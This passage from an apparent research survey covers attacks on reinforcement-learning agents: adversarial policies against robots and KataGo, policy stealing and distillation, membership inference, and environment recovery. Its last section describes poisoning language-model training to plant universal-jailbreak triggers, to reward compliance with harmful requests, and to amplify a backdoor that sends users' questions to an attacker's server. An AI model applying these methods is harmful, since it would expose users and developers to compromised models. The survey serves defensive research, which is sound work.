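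### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by *self-play*, here against earlier versions of their opponents. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. The attacking policies trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

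To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker but beats the adversarial one 99% of the time. The attack therefore works through what the runner observes, much like an adversarial example made of limb positions instead of pixels.

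Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. They won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the attack's success there.

The attack was weaker in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did far worse with four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes, which was 24 for the two-legged robots and 15 for the four-legged ones. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and a short observation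 does not guarantee safety. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated person learned to make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner, although the robot observed the whole state as a short list of numbers. That robot had trained only with people who moved at random.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only on that blocker lost the ability to handle ordinary ones, and a runner trained on both kinds lost to the ordinary blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversarial blockers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first one, but they had to physically trip the runner, which suggests that the retraining had removed some of the original weakness.

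### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsier than people, so better policies might have resisted the attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo plays like one of the top 100 players in Europe without search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

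The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, a level of access they call gray-box. Their program began with random weights and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones with more search. When looking ahead, the program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack took 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

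They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker used 2,223 GPU-days of compute, which they estimate is about 14% of KataGo's. Against the unpatched KataGo, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

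In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

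A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

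Wang and colleagues' program beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so to show that theirs was an attack, they looked for weaker players who could beat it, and found that amateurs can.

### Three defences and new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first, part of KataGo's own training since December 2022, was to start a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions with rings. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small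 neighbourhoods.

| Defence | Victim's visits | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
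| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes training the original KataGo attacker, which Tseng and colleagues used as a starting point. Adapting that attacker took about 410 GPU-days, while training the victim took 563.

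Every attack in the table except the first uses a variation on the ring. The first, the 91% attacker, sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo would have to capture a stone back immediately, but the *superko* rule prevents this because it forbids repeating an earlier board position.

The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo's extra training made it nearly immune to the original attacker. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the training also made that victim weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

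Defending against any one known attacker takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the victim while an attacker is still probing it.

A test against a fixed attack can make a defence look better than it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers, which reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. This estimate came from 24 recorded games by the original attacker, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

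The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, after these experiments. *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's newer transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. The win rates above may not apply to these networks, but Tseng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that greater strength or a transformer architecture would be enough to prevent such attacks.

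### Is this just poor generalisation?

One objection is that KataGo simply plays badly in positions it has rarely seen, whether or not an opponent is trying to exploit it. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments. Rings are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from other fights doesn't carry over well to them. Rings also vary in size, contents and the number of open points each group has, so the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker settles on the first flaw it finds and leaves many others undiscovered. That would explain why training on some rings didn't protect KataGo against others.

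The two-stone gift has a similar cause. The superko rule almost never matters, and the developer found that the network makes the same predictions in these positions whether or not the rule is in force. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake with the ring.

This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't make the weakness less serious. Suppose a blind spot comes up in one self-play game in 10,000 and always loses the game. Fixing it would raise the average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But an opponent that can reliably steer games to the blind spot would win nearly all of them.

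People also generalise well in these positions. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never reliably get a much better result by taking over. None of the defended programs meets that standard, since an amateur who took over could capture the stones inside the ring.

Go programs may still be unusually vulnerable because of how they train. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its blind spots. Evidence from other games suggests that the training method matters. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learns the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play with R-NaD, an algorithm designed to approach unexploitable play. Opponents trained to exploit frozen versions of Solly earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and steadily less against later ones.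 However, the test used a small three-player version of the game, and a stronger attacker might have found more weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all agents trained with an opponent.

### Better attackers, and cars

The original attack on robots rewarded the attacker only for winning. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write more detailed rewards, such as a bonus for unbalancing a sumo opponent. The process needed only four rounds. In each round, GPT-4o generated four reward functions, an attacker trained briefly on each, and GPT-4o selected the best as the basis for the next round.

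The attacker then trained further, with an extra reward at critical moments for making small changes to what the victim observed that caused large changes in its action. To check that their method picked the right moments, Jiang and colleagues forced the victim to act at random at those moments. In the penalty shoot-out, the victim's failure rate rose from 48% to 83%, compared with 51% when they chose the same number of moments at random.

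| Task | Gleave and colleagues' method | Method of Guo and others (2021) | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 27% | 33% | 54% |

The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. Gleave and colleagues reported an 86% win rate in You Shall Not Pass with their own method, not 51%, so the comparison probably depends on the victim and how carefully each attacker was tuned.

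Unlike Go, driving isn't a contest, and Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task. For example, pedestrians can easily hold up a car that always brakes for them, but this isn't a flaw in the car. Failures that a good driver would have avoided are more informative. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for failures by training the surrounding vehicles to cause them.

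*Beyond Crash* (2026) combines driving behaviour with the printed patches used against robots. An attacker's car drives in front of the victim, obeys the traffic rules, and displays patterns that steer the victim towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes. It needs the feedback loop because the attacker changes the patterns during the journey, but the victim's errors come from the patterns, not from the other car's driving alone.

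Developers can also use such attacks as tests. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not train an attacker but searches for situations where a policy fails. To test models that generate moves in board games, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) chooses the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

### Bystanders, teammates and messages

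The attacker can be a third party instead of the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks through agents that have no direct stake in the victim's task. Retraining the victims against three such agents failed to converge and harmed their normal performance. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player contests, worked with one attacker and one victim but failed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers trained again.

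A hostile teammate can ruin a shared task simply by refusing to do its part, which reveals little about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rules out plain sabotage by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner:

minimise U_victim(π_adv, π_victim) subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π_M)

Here U_victim is the victim's expected return, and BR(π_M) is the set of best responses to a partner π_M, which the attacker may choose. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and the victim has learned to keep left. The constraint rules out parking across the corridor, because that is not a best response to any partner. It allows the attacker to keep right, because that is the best response to a partner that also keeps right, and this blocks the victim every time. The attack then exploits the victim's reliance on a convention that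 other sensible partners might not share.

An attacker can influence a victim more directly when teammates exchange messages. A message is part of the receiver's observation, so a compromised teammate can write some of the victim's input, as an attacker does by planting text for a language agent to read. An opponent in a physical game can only influence that input by moving its body. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) studies teams of language agents that discuss chess moves while an imposter argues for bad ones. Its benchmark contains 37,352 labelled examples for testing detectors. The paper also evolves the imposter's strategies by repeated search, because a detector that catches a fixed imposter may miss one that adapts.

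## What can be stolen or inferred from a trained policy?

Someone who can only watch an agent act may be able to copy its policy, tell whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference), or work out the layout of its training environment. The first two attacks come from research on classifiers, while the third has no close equivalent in that research.

### Copying a policy by watching it

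An attacker who wants to copy a classifier has to query it. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), some attackers start with data similar to the victim model's training set, while others generate their own inputs and refine them using the victim model's outputs. A policy can also be copied by watching it act, without sending it any inputs. For example, anyone near a robot working in a public place can see its actions and often much of what it is responding to, and an attacker can record both and train a copy by imitation learning.

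Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, formally connect stealing a policy to imitation learning. The attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and record states and actions, but doesn't know its action probabilities, network or training algorithm. The copy must earn within δ of the victim's total reward, and its actions must differ from the victim's by no more than ξ on average. Chen and colleagues proved that a good enough imitation learning algorithm achieves both, provided it searches the same class of policies and the actions on which the copy and victim differ are worth less than δ.

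The proof compares the victim and the copy on the same sequence of states, so it leaves out the compounding errors of cloned policies described in the opening section. The practical attack partly addresses these errors with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The copy acts in the environment while a second network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and training continues until the two are hard to distinguish. This trains the copy on the states its own mistakes lead to, but the attacker needs an environment to run it in.

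The attacker also has to guess how the victim was trained. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded sequences of up to 200 actions, and trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. In CartPole, the network was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test sequences came from the same pool of agents as the training sequences, which may have made the task easier, but accuracy was still 72% to 80% for agents trained with different settings.

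An attacker who used the right algorithm could match a CartPole agent's score within a few attempts. When the victim was trained with PPO, the copy's action probabilities were also nearly identical to the victim's in 97% of states, while an agent trained from scratch with PPO behaved quite differently. When the attacker used PPO to copy an agent trained with another algorithm, the copy never reached the victim's score.

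CartPole has only two actions, and anyone can train an agent to play it. Chen and colleagues say that copying an agent takes about as much computation as training a new one, so theft makes most sense if the reward function is secret or hard to write. An attacker can also compute adversarial examples on the copy and transfer them to the victim. Wu and colleagues say in their survey that extraction attacks on agents remain limited compared with those on classifiers.

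### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden feature that lets an owner recognise a stolen model. *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) proposed a watermark that is in effect a harmless backdoor. During training, the owner rewards the policy for taking particular actions in a sequence of states that never occur in the normal task. The owner can later show a suspect policy the same sequence and check whether it takes the rewarded actions.

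Chen and colleagues put watermarks of this kind in CartPole agents and then copied the agents using recordings of their normal play. The copies played as well as the originals but did not respond to the secret sequence, because the recordings did not include it. This kind of watermark may expose someone who has taken the policy's weights, but not someone who has imitated its behaviour.

A watermark in ordinary behaviour is easier for an owner to check. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes one that an owner can detect from remote recordings of a robot, and reports that it preserves performance. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes one that uses the random noise from which many robot policies generate their actions. The provider produces this noise with a secret key, which leaves a faint correlation in the robot's commands.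 To check whether a service is secretly running its model, the provider scores the service's commands against the real key and several decoy keys. The watermark might not survive imitation, because a copy trained on recorded movements would use its own noise.

*FLARE* (2023) fingerprints a policy without changing it, so the policy's performance is unaffected. The fingerprint consists of universal perturbations that fool the owner's policy but not independently trained ones. Finding them takes some care because perturbations can transfer between policies, as Korkmaz's experiments on Atari showed, and one that fools every policy can't identify the owner's.

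### Copying reasoning models and language agents

*Distillation* is a form of imitation learning in which one language model is trained on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

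ThePrint reported that Anthropic later attributed a larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, more than 151 million between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A rate of roughly 860 exchanges per account per day should be easy to notice. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Those queries are harder to pick out because real users wrote them.

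In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The advisory lists reasoning, software engineering and agentic functions among the abilities allegedly copied. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot that month, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. These accusations come from competitors and their government, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much of a rival model's ability came from copying.

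A reasoning model's written steps are especially useful to someone trying to copy the model because they show how to reach an answer. Many developers therefore show users only a summary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important steps, which makes the model less trustworthy for honest users.

Another defence, Antidistillation Sampling, leaves the reasoning steps visible but makes them worse training material. As the model writes, the defence lowers the probability of words that would help a small stand-in for the copier's model learn. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that models defended this way could still reach the right answer while their reasoning deteriorated, for example by switching languages partway through. Measuring only final-answer accuracy would miss this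 deterioration. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning instead, and can also hide a watermark in it. The rewritten text harmed stronger copiers more, possibly because they learned the corrupted patterns better.

These defences may fail if the copier trains the copy further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a copy straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would keep training it. They found that after this further training, simple attacks using data from current commercial services improved the copy's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the original model's full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals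 enough to reconstruct the original model's reasoning even roughly.

One reason may be that GRPO learns from a prompt only if some responses in the group earn higher rewards than others. If a model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses will contain a correct one. If imperfect copying raises the success rate to 5%, that share rises to 34%, and reinforcement learning can then provide much of the remaining improvement. Someone copying a classifier has no comparable way to improve a poor copy without correct labels. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of queries could work better than protecting each answer separately.

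### Was this trajectory in the training data?

Most membership inference attacks exploit the fact that classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. An agent has no correct labels, and each of its actions may reflect all of its training data. The record at risk is also longer, because one patient's treatment or one driver's journey is a whole trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode), and its steps depend on one another.

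Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used those dependencies to attack offline agents controlling three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant). Their attacker sees only how the trained agent behaves, but can gather similar data and train "shadow" agents on it, so it knows exactly what each shadow agent learned from. The attacker pairs a trajectory from a shadow agent's training data with one that agent produced from the same starting state, and keeps only the actions. It also builds pairs using trajectories the agent did not train on. The attacker trains a neural network to tell the two kinds of pair apart, then applies it to the victim agent.

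The attack was more than 84% accurate on single trajectories and more than 97% accurate on batches of 50. When Gomrokchi and colleagues shuffled the steps of the training trajectories before training the attacker, accuracy fell significantly. Agents usually learn from steps drawn at random from a replay memory, but their behaviour still contains traces of the original sequences.

Accuracy also rose with the maximum episode length. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute this to better training, since agents that were allowed longer episodes earned more reward and behaved more predictably. But longer trajectories also gave the attacker more actions to compare, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

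High accuracy may not be enough to identify individual training trajectories. If only one in 100 candidate trajectories was in the training data, and the attack misclassified 16% of both members and non-members, only about 5% of the trajectories it flagged would be members. *TrajDeleter* (2024) argues that attacks designed for online agents assume control of the environment, which is unrealistic for offline data. It found almost no difference in training loss between trajectories an offline agent had learned from and those it hadn't, so training loss, the usual signal for attacks on classifiers, doesn't reveal membership there.

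*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot models that follow written instructions leak substantial information about their training data, even when the attacker sees only their actions. That data may include recordings made in homes and hospitals. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies the same risk in RLVR, where the model writes its own responses, so an attacker can't simply test whether it has memorized a fixed text.

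The same problem arises in on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The attack in *Leaky Students* (2026) samples new answers from the suspect model using the record in question. For each word y_t, it calculates

d_t = log p_T(y_t) − max_k log p_k(y_t)

Here p_T is the suspect model's probability for that word, given the text so far, and each p_k comes from a reference model trained without the record. If the suspect model consistently gives the record's words higher probabilities than every reference model does, the record is more likely to have been in the suspect model's training data.

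### Recovering the training environment

An agent that gathers its own data may have no personal records to leak, but it can still reveal where it trained. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that an agent trained on a simple navigation task took the same winding route to its goal after they removed all the obstacles. It had memorised the map, so its route showed where the walls had been.

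They then tried to recover 20 floor plans, each a grid of 49 squares, from agents that sensed the distance to obstacles in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy and knew the possible states, actions and rewards. It also knew some rules the plans followed, for example, that all free squares were connected and walls were one square thick.

The attack used a genetic algorithm. It started with random floor plans, worked out the best policy for each, and scored each plan by how often that policy agreed with the victim's. It kept the best plans, combined and randomly altered others to make new ones, and repeated the process.

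On average, the attack correctly classified 95.8% of squares as wall or free space for agents trained with policy gradients, missing about two squares per plan. For DQN agents, it classified 89.6% correctly, missing about five. Random search classified 69% correctly for policy-gradient agents and 61% for DQN agents. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy-gradient agents leaked more because the attacker could see the probability of every action, but only the preferred action of a DQN.

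In a second set of experiments, the attacker had to identify the training environment from a list of candidates. The attacker trained agents in each candidate environment, measured how well they performed in all the others, and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern of performance.

| Task | What the attacker tried to identify | Options | Correct by guessing | Correct with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
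| Hopper | Body weight, joint friction or motor strength | 6 | 17% | 81.3% |
| HalfCheetah | Body weight, joint friction or motor strength | 6 | 17% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | Speed setting of the robot's body | 9 | 11% | 88.9% |
| Car racing | How slippery the road was | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

A car's results on all five road surfaces together were more informative than its best result alone. A car trained on a normal road, for example, did equally well on rough ones, so the attacker couldn't identify the training surface simply by picking the one where the car did best.

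Leakage of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) has no close equivalent in classifiers because their training data contain no such probabilities. Model inversion attacks on classifiers can recover features of training examples, such as a typical face for a given name. A good policy depends on where each action leads, so its choices carry information about the transition probabilities even if the attacker never sees a training record. Pan and colleagues compare their task to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward function from an expert's behaviour. In their task, the attacker knows the reward function and infers the dynamics.

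A policy's behavior often has more than one explanation. If a robot always leaves a room by the left door, the right door may be blocked or may lead to a longer route. The attack therefore needs the extra rules or a list of candidates. Pan and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of knowledge to study the worst case. A 49-square grid is also far simpler than a real building.

### Differential privacy and dataset audits

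Differential privacy, which appeared earlier as a defence against poisoning, also limits how much a trained policy can reveal about any one record. Let M be a training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one trajectory. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible policies,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, training on the two datasets produces almost the same distribution of policies, so no attacker can reliably tell whether the trajectory was included.

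Protecting single steps gives a much weaker guarantee than protecting whole trajectories. If δ is zero and ε is 0.01 for one step, the guarantee for a person with 1,000 steps has ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Recent work such as *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) therefore protects whole trajectories. This may still be too weak if one doctor supplies hundreds of trajectories, so *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) protects everything that comes from one expert.

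Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, report almost no loss of performance with a medium-sized dataset. Their theory covers only linear MDPs and tasks with finitely many states and actions. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this restriction limits where such methods apply, and extends trajectory-level privacy to neural networks. Performance can drop more with neural networks. In the HalfCheetah experiment with differential privacy described earlier, the noise added during training lowered the average return by up to 14%. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* also found it hard to reduce leakage from these models without making the robot worse at its task.

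Membership inference can also help the owner of a dataset. *SoK* (2024) describes an audit as a yes-or-no test of whether a suspect model learned from the owner's data, and a tool called ORL-Auditor does this for offline reinforcement learning. *TrajDeleter* uses a related test to check whether an agent has forgotten a trajectory, by comparing the agent's estimated values along that trajectory with those of shadow agents that trained on it. These audits don't change the policy, so they don't reduce its performance. But they rely on the leakage that differential privacy suppresses, so strong protection for the people in a dataset also makes unauthorised use of it harder to prove.

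Trajectory-level privacy doesn't hide a floor plan either. Every trajectory comes from the same building, so removing one changes little about what the policy reveals of the layout. Pan and colleagues suggest training agents in many different environments so that they rely on their sensors instead of memorising one map, but they did not test this as a defence.

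## How can reinforcement learning of language models be poisoned?

An attacker can poison the reinforcement learning of a language model by mislabelling human preference data, by adding prompts on which harmful behaviour earns a reward, or by training the model earlier into a habit that reinforcement learning will later reward. The last attack can work even when the reinforcement learning data is clean and the checker that assigns rewards has not been tampered with.

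In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, so an attacker who adds a poisoned example can write the exact answer the model should learn. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, point out that an attacker can therefore tamper only with the prompts and the rewards. If the model uses tools during training, the attacker may also control part of its environment. Either way, the model has to produce the unwanted behaviour at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce a response that never occurs.

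### Mislabelled preferences

In RLHF, false labels affect the language model only if the reward model learns the false preference and the language model then finds answers that the reward model overrates. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that this can plant a backdoor. They tampered with preference data so that a secret word in the prompt acted as a "universal jailbreak", which made the trained model comply with harmful requests in general. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack failed if less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. RankPoison, a 2024 attack with a narrower aim, only made the model write much longer answers when a trigger was present.

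Some attackers may not need access to the dataset. If a company trains on ratings from ordinary users, anyone with an account can contribute labels. Hilel and colleagues studied this route in 2025. A user also has more control than a hired annotator, who usually rates answers to someone else's prompts. An attacker with a user account can write the prompt and keep asking until the model gives an answer they want to promote.

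The number of false labels an attacker needs is easiest to calculate for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse policies that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. For a comparison between answers a and a′, let Δψ be the difference between their features. Let o be +1 if the label prefers a and −1 if it prefers a′. Let z measure how much more the current policy favours a over a′ than the starting model did. The loss for that comparison is −log σ(oβz), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Its gradient is

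- −oβ σ(−oβz) Δψ with the original label
- +oβ σ(oβz) Δψ with the label flipped

Flipping a comparison's label changes the gradient by exactly oβΔψ, whatever the policy has learned so far, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The attacker therefore needs a set of comparisons whose changes add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. Yang and colleagues assume that no answer's feature vector has a norm above 1, so one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two methods that find one under certain conditions.

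Suppose all 1,000 comparisons are between the same two answers, A and B, and 800 of the labels prefer A. If we ignore the small penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, DPO trains the model until it implies an 80% chance that an annotator prefers A. To lower this to 40%, the attacker has to flip 400 labels. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the attacker has to flip 4,000.

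The attacker has to change a fixed share of the data, as with the logged rewards discussed earlier. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues that the same is true of an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. Both results concern attackers who want to impose a whole policy. A backdoor may need less poisoned data, because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so provide little evidence against the backdoor's behavior.

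### Prompts that penalise refusal

Guo and colleagues attacked reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by adding 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples, or about 2% of the data, without changing the automatic checker. Each poisoned prompt combined a harmful request with a question that has a checkable answer, and a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the question. The checker graded only the answer to the question, so a harmful response could earn the full reward.

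Safety training makes harmful responses rare but doesn't eliminate them, and a model that writes many responses to the same prompt will occasionally produce one. GRPO then scores each response relative to its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one response in a group of eight complies and answers correctly, while the other seven refuse. The compliant response gets a reward of 1 and the refusals get 0, so their scores relative to the group are about +2.6 and −0.4. Training then makes compliance more likely and refusal less likely, even though the checker includes no penalty for refusing. If all eight refuse, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

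The table shows results for models trained on mathematics problems. The middle columns give the share of harmful responses when the trigger is present.

| Model | Harmful, clean training | Harmful, poisoned training | Benchmark accuracy, clean / poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% / 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% / 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% / 68.1% |
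| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% / 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% / 38.1% |

Results were similar for science and programming. Across the three tasks, poisoning raised the rate of harmful responses by 41 to 65 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives an average of 73%, which looks too high if it means percentage points.) Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of cleanly trained models on safety. Guo and colleagues chose the poisoned prompts by testing them on Llama 3 models, but the prompts also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target model.

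Checking the answer keys would not reveal the attack, because the keys are correct. However, the harmful requests are visible in the prompts, so a prompt filter might catch this version of it.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

An attacker who can't reach the reinforcement learning data can try to poison an earlier stage of training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The poisoned examples trained each model to send the user's question to a server run by the attacker and to use the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server on only 0% to 0.2% of prompts, so the behavior was almost undetectable.

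Lai and colleagues then ran GRPO with clean data and an ordinary reward. The server returned correct answers, so responses that used it received higher rewards than the model's own attempts, and GRPO reinforced those that used the server.

| | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted the server before reinforcement learning | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Afterwards, on training prompts | Nearly 100% | About 98% |
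| Afterwards, on held-out questions | About 20% | About 13% |

For Qwen3-8B, the rate on training prompts stayed at zero for 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300, so a test early in the run could have missed the problem. In three repeats with Haiku, the rate reached 40% to 65%.

Someone watching the rewards would have had little reason for alarm. In another run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the share of responses that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the improvement probably came from the server.

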